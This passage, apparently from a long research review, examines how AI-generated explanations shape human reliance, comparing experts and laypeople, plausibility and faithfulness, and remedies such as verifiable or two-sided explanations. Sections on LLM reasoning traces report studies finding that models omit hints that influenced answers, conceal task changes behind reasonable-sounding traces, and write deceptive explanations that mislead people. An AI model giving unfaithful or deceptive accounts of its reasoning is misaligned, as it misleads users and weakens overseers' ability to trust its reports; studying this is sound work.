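
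This comparison is fairer, but the measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance. Each participant saw only two or three images that the system got wrong. A physician who ignored the system and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of getting two such images wrong, and would then probably be counted as deferential. Someone who knows more dermatology is more likely to get one of those images right, and so less likely to be counted as deferential, even if she is no better at resisting advice.

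The physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. The system was right about 80% of the time, but even with its help, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time. They included it among their three answers about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have listed the system's answer as a possibility without ranking it first. In at least a fifth of the cases where the system was right, they left the correct diagnosis out.

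LLM explanations may have made this worse. The next table shows their effect on accuracy in percentage points, compared with the prediction alone and adjusted for differences such as age and gender. The brackets show the range of effects compatible with the data.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | +5.1 (−2.4 to +12.6) | −6.2 (−13.7 to +1.3) |
| Physicians | −10.0 (−22.1 to +2.1) | +2.8 (−9.3 to +14.9) |

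The effects are in the predicted directions. Explanations moved laypeople towards the system's answer and seem to have moved physicians away from it, perhaps by giving them something to disagree with, but every range includes zero. The only clear result comes from combining the two columns for laypeople. LLM explanations widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (p = 0.032), which means laypeople followed the system more closely.

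### Physicians' confidence

Among physicians who saw LLM explanations, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI help. Xu and colleagues describe this as better calibration and suggest that the physicians thought harder because they were wary of LLMs.

The correlation probably compares physicians with each other, because the reported p-value implies only about 26 data points. If so, it shows that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate. It doesn't show that any physician could tell which of her own diagnoses were wrong, or that her confidence matched her accuracy. Among laypeople, LLM explanations had the opposite effect when the system was wrong, and made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

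Xu tells Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI system's explanation against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is close to the plausibility heuristic, except that the layperson has little to compare the explanation with.

If Xu is right, expertise should help less when doctors see the explanation before they have made a diagnosis. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that physicians deferred more when they saw the system's answer first. The increase was largest with LLM explanations, at 19 percentage points. This figure uses the same flawed measure of deference, but the flaw matters less here because the researchers randomly assigned the order, so physicians' knowledge should have been similar in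 both groups.

### Why would a vague explanation be more convincing?

Zewe also reports that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The plausibility heuristic doesn't easily explain this, because a vague explanation has less content to match. The finding also seems to conflict with the Linda experiment, in which people judged a longer description more probable because its extra detail fitted what they had been told about Linda.

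The preprint's evidence for the claim is indirect. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was, and the researchers called an explanation low quality if it averaged below 3 out of 5 on either measure. A low-quality explanation could therefore be either vague or specific but false.

When the system was right and the explanations were low quality, LLM explanations helped laypeople about 9 points more than similar images and about 11 points more than heat maps. When the explanations were high quality, the three types helped about equally. These comparisons are between text and pictures of the same quality, so they don't show that laypeople preferred poor text to good text.

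In the paper's regression, low-quality LLM explanations raised accuracy by about 10 points more than high-quality ones when the system was right, but lowered it by only about 1 point more when the system was wrong. If laypeople generally found poor explanations more persuasive, we would expect a large difference in both cases.

Even if the finding is sound, the heuristic could explain it. A vague reason such as "the colour is uneven" fits many moles and contradicts almost nothing a layperson believes. The employment counsellors lost confidence mainly when an explanation contained none of the causes they relied on, and a vague explanation may be persuasive because it avoids such conflicts. An expert would consider the same reason weak evidence because she knows how many harmless moles have uneven colour.

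The laypeople also had some mental model of melanoma. Before the experiment, the researchers taught them a standard checklist of warning signs, including asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours. The researchers also told GPT-4V to follow this checklist in its explanations. When GPT-4V wrote that one half of a harmless mole did not match the other, it was applying a rule the participants had just learned. The participants knew that asymmetry was a warning sign but had little idea how much was normal.

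But the laypeople may have found fluent text reassuring regardless of its content. The experiment can't rule this out because none of its fluent explanations contradicted the checklist.

### Specialists and explanations in their own terms

Explanations seem to have helped dermatologists, who know much more about moles than primary care physicians do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI system's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

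*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that the system's explanations closely matched dermatologists' own. The explanations raised the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. The plausibility heuristic would predict this, but the comparison was with a system that gave no explanations, so any explanation might have had the same effect. Specialists can also check a stated reason against the image, as the radiologists could, so their extra trust may have been partly justified.

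### What experts look at

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues tested plausibility and faithfulness separately. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various imaginary AI systems for classifying images. Participants saw a heat map that highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of each image, along with a very high or very low score for how faithfully the heat map described the system. The researchers told them that every system was 97% accurate.

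One task was to tell lobar pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors already knew how to do. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught only the students to do. Each group was therefore expert in one task and ignorant of the other.

Participants gave recommendations from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much a relevant heat map and a high faithfulness score each raised recommendations, on average across two comparisons.

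| Task and group | Relevant heat map | High faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies, students (taught) | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Butterflies, doctors (not taught) | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| X-rays, doctors (trained) | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| X-rays, students (untrained) | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, while experts base theirs on whether an explanation agrees with what they know. The evidence about experts is strong. The groups swapped roles between the two tasks, and in both, the people who knew the task cared a great deal about whether the heat map made sense.

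The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of the four faithfulness comparisons for laypeople passed the strict test for statistical significance, and that was among doctors looking at butterflies. On the X-rays, the students barely responded to either kind of information. The doctors responded to the faithfulness score more than the students did.

The doctors also seem to have rejected systems whose explanations looked wrong without caring much whether those explanations were faithful. When the heat map highlighted the relevant part of the X-ray, a high faithfulness score raised their recommendation by 0.82 points, although this just missed significance. When it highlighted an irrelevant part, the score made a difference of only 0.11 points. Yet an absurd heat map is a good reason to worry about a system only if the heat map is faithful.

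The laypeople who did respond to faithfulness relied on a score shown on the screen. They hadn't judged the explanation's faithfulness themselves, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue people can't do. One student said they used the score because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". Explanations seldom come with such a score, so laypeople would usually have to rely on something else, such as how confident the explanation sounds.

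### Knowing about AI

Expertise in a domain such as medicine or lending is different from knowing how AI systems and their explanations work. Domain knowledge can help a loan officer notice that a reason is false. An officer who understands AI might know that an LLM can write sensible reasons for a rating it had no part in, or that a feature can contribute to a prediction without causing defaults. She could then be suspicious of an explanation even when it fits her beliefs.

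People with a background in AI show little sign of using this knowledge reliably. Most of Chen and colleagues' participants had worked with machine learning, and they still abandoned correct answers after finding an explanation agreeable. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, however, people with no experience of AI were especially bad at telling right advice from wrong when given written explanations.

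*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students on an AI course with 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots moved identically and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in ordinary English, another only announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers.

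The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. One wrote that the method was unclear but the robot was evidently doing some mathematics. Others thought they could use the numbers to find and fix faults, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some of the online workers were impressed for a different reason. One considered the robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible.

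Neither group checked the reasons against what it knew about boulders and lava. The numbers may have looked right to the AI students because they expected good AI systems to calculate. The online workers' reaction is harder to reconcile with the plausibility heuristic, since they had nothing to match the numbers with.

Ehsan and colleagues call both reactions "unwarranted faith in numbers", but the students were partly right. The numbers were the robot's estimates of the value of each possible move, and it always chose the move with the highest estimate. They were therefore the most faithful of the three explanations, although they did not show why one move was worth more than another. A separate language system wrote the English reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud, and participants as a whole ranked the robot with those reasons highest.

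The experiment measured only rankings, and participants never had to accept or reject advice, so it doesn't show whether the students would have made mistakes by relying on the numbers. The groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one was made up of university students and the other of people doing paid tasks online.

### Experts differ from other people in many ways

Most comparisons between experts and novices have the same problem, because researchers can randomly assign who sees an explanation but not who has medical training. Physicians may resist an AI system because they know more, because they are used to taking responsibility for decisions, or because they don't want a machine to replace them. Only the first reason would support the prediction about mental models.

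Experts may also just be more confident. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* defines experts as people who see themselves as knowledgeable, whatever their qualifications. Such people might reject a good explanation because they are sure of themselves, even if their beliefs are mostly wrong. The property experts who were most confident in their beliefs gave the least weight to explanations that contradicted those beliefs. Professional experience doesn't guarantee that such confidence is justified.

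Some experiments avoid part of this problem by varying what people know about the task instead of comparing professions. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) had 96 people judge an AI system's readings of handwritten numerals, either familiar ones or those used in Kannada, an Indian language. Familiarity affected how correct people thought the answers were and how helpful they found the explanations. Han and colleagues' butterfly lesson, a similar case, shows that a few minutes of teaching can make people judge a system by whether its heat map makes sense.

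But in both experiments, people were given either valid knowledge or none. To test whether the validity of a mental model matters, researchers could randomly teach some people a true rule for identifying butterflies and others a false one that sounds just as sensible. Both groups should then reject explanations that conflict with what they learned, but only those taught the true rule should become better at recognising bad advice.

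## What happens when explanations are produced to sound plausible?

The more often wrong advice comes with a plausible explanation, the less such an explanation should raise the loan officer's confidence. A company raises that rate when it tests several versions of an explanation on users and keeps the most convincing one. Training an LLM on people's ratings may also raise it, even if nobody intends to mislead.

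### Choosing the most convincing explanation

The AI system in the earlier calculation was right in 70 of 100 cases and gave plausible explanations for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Suppose an LLM now writes several candidate explanations for each answer, each with the same 90% or 30% chance of seeming plausible to the officer, and she sees only the most convincing one. She will see a plausible explanation unless every candidate seems implausible, so with n independent candidates the chance is 1 − 0.7ⁿ for a wrong answer and 1 − 0.1ⁿ for a right one. Three candidates raise the chance from 30% to 66% for wrong answers and from 90% to 99.9% for right ones.

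In the last column of the table, the officer gives the opposite answer whenever the explanation seems implausible.

| Candidates per answer | Right answers with a plausible explanation (of 70) | Wrong answers with one (of 30) | Chance that a plausibly explained answer is right | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 9 | 87.5% | 84 |
| 2 | 69 | 15 | 82% | 84 |
| 3 | 70 | 20 | 78% | 80 |
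| 5 | 70 | 25 | 74% | 75 |
| 10 | 70 | 29 | 71% | 71 |

The system's answers are the same in every row. Explanations for right answers were already plausible, so selection mostly made the explanations for wrong answers more plausible. Choosing between two candidate explanations does no harm overall, because the officer mistakenly rejects fewer right answers. With ten candidates, she does barely better than if she accepted every answer. If she still gives a plausibly explained answer an 87.5% chance of being right, she is now overconfident by about 17 percentage points.

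Because of the selection, she doesn't see how many of the ten candidates seem plausible. If she saw all ten, she could easily tell a typical right answer from a typical wrong one, because nine would seem plausible for the right answer and three for the wrong one.

Real candidates wouldn't be independent, since one LLM's explanations for the same answer tend to share faults, so the decline would be slower than in the table.

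Much of the selection for plausibility happens before users see an explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports that researchers commonly demonstrate an explanation method with a few examples that look reasonable and may be cherry-picked. Citing the same review, Jin and colleagues report in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation scored explanations on plausibility, making it the most popular criterion. For LLMs, *From Plausible to Actionable* points to training that rewards coherent and helpful answers, and to the models' tendency to agree with users.

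### Why Jacovi and Goldberg separated plausibility from faithfulness

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg warned that researchers were confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Their example was a program that developers train on human-written explanations and then use to explain another system's decisions. The program learns what a human explanation sounds like, but nothing guarantees that its explanations reflect how the other system made its decisions.

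Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the system's actual reasoning. They argue that because the explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Even comparing a system's explanations with ones that people wrote rewards the system for citing what people think it should have used. Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment with punctuation marks shows that explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Since every explanation simplifies, they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and decide whether that is enough for its purpose, rather than demand perfect faithfulness.

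### The case against aiming for plausibility

Jin and colleagues argue that developers should not use plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanations, even if the explanations are already reasonably faithful. One of their arguments is a theorem about people working with AI systems. Suppose the system is right in a share A of cases and the person, working alone, in a share H. The person accepts the system's advice in a share a of cases and otherwise uses their own answer. If acceptance depends on plausibility, and plausibility has nothing to do with whether the advice is right, their joint accuracy is

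T = a × A + (1 − a) × H

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the better of A and H. If the system is right 80% of the time, the officer 70%, and she accepts 90% of its advice, together they are right 79% of the time. More plausible explanations would bring them closer to 80%, but the bank could get 80% by using the system without her.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the two together do better than either alone. Suppose she accepts 95% of the right advice but only half of the wrong advice. In 100 cases, she rejects 10 wrong answers and gets 7 of those cases right herself. She also rejects 4 right answers and gets about 1 of those cases wrong. The joint score is about 86%.

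The theorems don't account for what people know about their own abilities. An officer who recognises the cases she is good at could beat both scores even if the explanations gave her no information.

Jin and colleagues also argue that an explanation can be understandable without being plausible. If an AI system identifies a bee in a photograph because of the flower beneath it, a heat map with a caption naming the flower makes the reasoning clear, but most people would find that reasoning poor. A developer who selected explanations for plausibility would tend to discard this one, even though it reveals a fault in the system.

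Evidence about people comes from a reanalysis of a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain tumours from MRI scans with an AI system's help. The surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how closely the system's heat map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final grade agreed with the system's and 3.82 when it did not. The plausibility heuristic predicts this difference, but a surgeon who had already decided the system was wrong would probably also find its heat map a poor match.

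Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods of producing heat maps for brain scans. Methods with higher average plausibility also gave plausible explanations for more wrong predictions. This is almost inevitable, because a method that makes all explanations more plausible also does so for wrong predictions. The comparison doesn't show whether the difference in plausibility between explanations for correct and wrong predictions shrank. There may have been little difference to begin with, since their earlier work on two medical tasks found no significant difference.

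They still see a use for plausibility as a signal. Their objection is to raising it without regard to whether the answer is right.

### The reply that explanations must make sense

An explanation is useless if its reader can't understand it, however faithful it is. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) holds that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. The bee example challenges the claim that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, because people can understand a reason they think is bad.

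Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, defend a more limited version. They interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nursing staff wanted concrete help that made sense for the patient in front of them and sounded like a colleague's advice, and they never asked how an algorithm worked. Meske and colleagues therefore propose that explanations prioritise "contextual plausibility" over exhaustive technical detail.

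But they require explanations to be accurate as well as plausible. An explanation must match the evidence it claims to represent, be factually correct, and agree with accepted professional knowledge. It may leave out secondary factors, but it may never give reasons that the evidence doesn't support. They concede that a plausible explanation that fails these tests invites too much trust where the stakes are highest.

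This answers part of Jin and colleagues' objection, since explanations that passed the tests would contain no invented reasons. It doesn't fully restore the link between plausibility and validity. A high-risk rating for the trainee surgeon could pass every test if the system really relied on her eight months in the job and lenders generally mistook that for a warning sign. Someone also has to carry out the tests, while judging plausibility takes seconds. Meske and colleagues illustrated their proposal with mock-ups but didn't test whether it improves decisions.

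### Do LLMs' stated reasons reflect what produced the answer?

An LLM can write an explanation after answering, or it can first work through the problem in writing, producing a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Either can read like a faithful account of how the LLM reached its answer. To test a trace, researchers often add a hint to the question that points to a particular answer. If the LLM follows the hint but doesn't mention it in the trace, the trace omits part of what produced the answer.

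In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning traces of two LLMs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned hints that had influenced their answers. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the traces often left these out, and were faithful as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint. Both LLMs are now well behind the best available, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems.

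Such figures also depend on how researchers score the traces. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a trace counts as faithful only if it shows that the hint was a reason for the answer. Mentioning the hint and then reasoning independently isn't enough. The judges were other LLMs that received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, so they could have missed an acknowledgment of the hint's influence in a longer one.

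Explanations do better when tested on whether they help someone predict what an LLM will do, as they should if they are at least partly faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used other LLMs as predictors and found that explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. For the best LLMs, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. So the explanations contained information about how the LLMs made decisions, but most of the prediction errors remained.

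These findings are compatible because an LLM can leave out one influence and accurately report others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the LLM needs the written steps to solve the problem. An LLM that doesn't need them may keep writing steps long after it has settled on an answer. A hint makes the written steps less necessary, so tests that use hints may find more unfaithfulness than tests that use ordinary hard problems.

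Some unfaithful reasoning leaves signs in an LLM's internal activity that a reader who has only the text, such as a loan officer, can't see. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested seven open LLMs, which either solved maths problems or justified answers they had been given. Both kinds of trace ended in the same correct answer. The researchers could tell them apart from internal activity better than chance in every LLM, though least well in those trained to imitate reasoning systems.

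A reasonable-sounding trace can also hide that an LLM has changed the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) concerns a different kind of faithfulness, whether LLMs stick to a source text when their task requires it. In 65.1% of its traces on the study's "opposing sources", Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in the output. Someone who read such a trace without the original instruction would think the LLM was responsibly checking facts. GPT-4o, an older LLM, more often discussed the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the content.

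None of this means developers trained the traces to sound convincing. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that developers mostly reward traces that end in the right answer. This favours whatever leads to correct answers, whether or not the steps are valid, so a correct answer may come with faulty reasoning.

*From Plausible to Actionable* calls LLM explanations "questionably faithful" but also doubts the usual tests of faithfulness. One test is to delete the words identified as important in an explanation and check whether the answer changes. An LLM might still give the same answer from general knowledge, or give a different one because of a missing comma. It can also answer differently when asked the same question twice.

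The paper proposes judging explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions, but its claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation is too strong. If an LLM cites two missed payments, the officer can look them up and take them into account even if they didn't influence the rating. But she needs a faithful explanation to find out whether the system relied on the applicant's postcode.

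### What misleading explanations do to people

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how much explanations add to the effect of wrong advice. They analysed 11,780 ratings of news headlines by 589 people, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. Some saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an LLM far weaker than current ones.

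| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The label accounted for most of the misleading effect, but adding a deceptive explanation increased the label's effect by more than 40%. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by the label alone. Adding explanations didn't mislead them significantly more than it misled others, which suggests that the explanations persuaded people more through their content than through trust in AI.

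Danry and colleagues found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, and concluded that the deceptive explanations were more persuasive. But someone whose first rating was roughly right had more room to change it when the system contradicted it than when the system agreed, so this comparison doesn't show that the false reasons were more convincing than the true ones.

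The researchers also classed an explanation as logically invalid if its reasons, even if true, would not have established that the label was correct. When the system wrongly called a false headline true, people rated the headline 0.35 points lower if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. Danry and colleagues take this to mean that people found invalid explanations less credible, and they see promise in teaching people to spot bad logic.

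The result for true headlines complicates this. When the system wrongly called a true headline false, an invalid explanation should have left belief in the headline higher, because it gave people less reason to accept the label. Instead, belief was an estimated 0.31 points lower, although that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Perhaps invalid explanations made people doubt any headline they accompanied, which would look like good judgement if the headline was false but like being fooled if it was true.

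In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted an AI system's answers to exam questions. Each person saw 10 right answers with sound explanations and 30 wrong answers with misleading ones. The researchers define the "trust miscalibration gap" as average trust in the wrong answers minus average trust in the right ones. Despite its name, the gap measures discrimination, or how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. A score near zero means people trust both about equally, and a large negative score means they trust the right answers much more.

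For each rating, people also chose what it was based on. They chose the explanation about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong.

| | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Rating based on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
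| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

The first row is what we would expect from the selection example. Before the experiment, Fan and colleagues used an LLM to rate how trustworthy the explanations seemed and removed those with the lowest ratings. People who relied on the remaining explanations trusted right and wrong answers almost equally.

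But what people said they had based their ratings on determined which of the first two rows they fell into. Someone who recognised an error would naturally say that the rating was based on prior knowledge, so the row for explanations would be left with the errors people missed. Everyone saw explanations, so the experiment also can't show how much trust the explanations added. And the near-zero gap doesn't describe the participants as a whole. At every level of education, they trusted wrong answers less than right ones, by 0.19 points among those with the least formal education and by 0.51 to 0.59 among graduates.

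The differences between subjects may depend on what people could check. A reader can check a step in a maths problem or an LSAT question on the page, but can't confirm a claim about a drug that way. History fits this explanation less well, because an exam question seldom contains the evidence needed to answer it. Participants may have remembered more history than medicine.

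## What helps people check an explanation instead of judging how it sounds?

The loan officer asked whether the reasons made sense because checking whether the rating was right would have taken an afternoon. A designer could make that check quicker, so that she no longer needs to rely on the easier question. Other remedies give her opposing reasons to compare, have her form a view before she sees the system's, or add information such as sources and warnings. *Show me the evidence* (2026) separates remedies that get people to weigh the evidence themselves from remedies that teach them how reliable the system is.

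Almost any of these remedies could make her accept fewer wrong ratings. Telling her that the system is useless would do that too, but she would also reject more of the right ratings. Roughly speaking, a remedy improves discrimination only if it lowers acceptance of wrong advice more than it lowers acceptance of right advice.

### Making the answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system's answer is only that a path exists from the entrance to the exit, a person must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall.

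Many problems in computer science have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. For example, it can take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

Suppose an explanation lets a person recognise every right answer, and she solves the remaining cases herself. If the system is right in a share A of cases and she is right in a share H, their joint accuracy is

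T = A + (1 − A) × H

With a system that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time, T is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 94%. If acceptance is unrelated to whether the advice is right, the two together cannot beat 80%. In Fok and Weld's example, even a system that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. The formula assumes that the person does as well on the system's errors as on other cases, so its result is too high if they tend to make the same mistakes.

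Whether an explanation helps people check an answer depends on the question. If a system says which of three exits is nearest, drawing the path to one exit proves little, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can settle where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't settle whether the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. In the tutoring study *AI Knows Best?*, highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on how often people followed wrong suggestions.

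On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. The person needs to know whether the path reaches the exit, not whether the system found it that way.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI system did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it was true even without explanations. This evidence is not decisive, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. They also class Bansal and colleagues' explanations of LSAT questions as uncheckable, although LLM explanations of such questions later helped people in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. A stronger test would measure how long people take to check each explanation and use that to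 predict where explanations will help.

Loans are a hard case because nobody can verify today that a borrower will default next year. Fok and Weld note that two identical applicants may get the same rating, yet one may repay and the other default. It would be odd to say that the loan officer relied on the system properly in one case and improperly in the other, so they prefer to ask whether she followed her own judgment or the system's according to which was more likely to be right. An explanation could still save her some time by linking each reason to the bank's records of similar applicants. She could then check whether the reasons were good, though not whether this applicant would repay.

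### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose, not necessarily consciously, between engaging with a task and relying on the system. They weigh the effort of engaging against what they gain by being right. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it. Many researchers instead attribute overreliance to cognitive biases, on the view that an explanation makes people trust the system more or fixes their attention on its answer.

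The researchers tested this with 731 people in five maze experiments. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system picked the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Drew the path on an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Drew the path on a hard maze | Fell |
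| Wrote the path as directions ("left, up, right") | No clear change |
| Turned the path blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to 0% |
| Paid 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Fell |

The first four rows compare an explanation with the answer alone. On hard mazes, drawing the path also raised overall accuracy. The system was usually right, so people who had just become more suspicious would probably have done worse.

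In the last experiment, people could solve a maze with only the system's answer for 100 credits or with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. They valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

The effect of the bonus is evidence against the idea that overreliance is unavoidable, but not against the plausibility heuristic. The cost-benefit account predicts when people will skip the check, and the heuristic describes what they do instead. The mazes provide little evidence about the heuristic because people have no beliefs about where a maze's path should go, so a line through a wall can be wrong without seeming implausible. Also, only 15 people saw the blue path, and it made the error very easy to spot. A system that could detect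 where its paths crossed walls could have corrected them.

In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people almost stopped saying that they didn't know once they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. Financial consequences only partly restored their willingness to say so. Advice that conflicted with people's tentative views made them more confident. The paper's interpretation is that a fluent answer ended their deliberation too early, which resembles Nguyen's idea that people stop inquiring once a matter feels clear.

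### Supplying the opposing case

An officer who sees only reasons for a high-risk rating may never ask how good the reasons for a low-risk one would be. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether showing people both sides would help.

The participants were 125 high-school graduates. Each saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, with answers from the LLM DeepSeek-R1, four of them right and four wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. They earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

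The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, another LLM's after-the-fact argument for the answer, or a case for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
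| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw a two-sided explanation. Both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for the group that saw only answers. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, while an explanation that argued only for the answer raised acceptance of both. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations improved discrimination.

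The paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, leads to the same conclusion. It was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for those who saw the case for the answer, 41.9% for those who saw the trace and 40.9% for those who saw both sides.

The two-sided explanations still have an advantage where missed errors have serious consequences, because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements. Even if we treat these as independent, the data are compatible with two-sided explanations doing anything from narrowing the gap by 5 points to widening it by 34.

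The ratings of the traces bear more directly on the plausibility heuristic. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They seem to have accepted answers whose reasoning made sense to them, which did little to help them judge correctly. However, they rated the traces after judging the answers, and may have been less willing to call a trace helpful if they had just rejected its answer.

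An opposing case also helps only if it is weaker when the answer is right. In one example from the paper, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer was that someone might misapply a rule or make a mistake in a later step, which is true of almost any integral. If an LLM can argue equally well against right and wrong answers, reading both sides will make people more cautious without helping them see which answers to reject. It might even make people doubt judgments they would have got right on their own. On problems that participants said they could answer immediately, those who saw both sides judged 61.5% of R1's answers correctly, compared with 80% for those who saw only the answers, though there were presumably few such problems.

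### Withholding the recommendation

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) goes further and proposes removing the AI system's recommendation. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

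With such a tool, the loan officer might suggest that an applicant is low risk. The tool would show her six years of rent paid on time as evidence for this and two missed payments as evidence against. She could then ask about a high-risk rating and see the evidence for and against that too. Miller argues that this suits how people make decisions, by thinking of a few possibilities and looking for evidence about each. It should also stop people from fixating on the system's answer. Palod and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because participants saw R1's answer and read arguments only about that answer.

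Evaluative AI gives the officer no recommendation to overrely on, so researchers have to judge it by whether her decisions improve, which they may not. If she is right 70% of the time on her own and the system would have been right 80% of the time, the evidence has to raise her accuracy by at least 10 percentage points for her to do as well as she would by following the system's ratings. She may also judge each piece of evidence by how plausible it seems. Miller recommends the approach only for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about.

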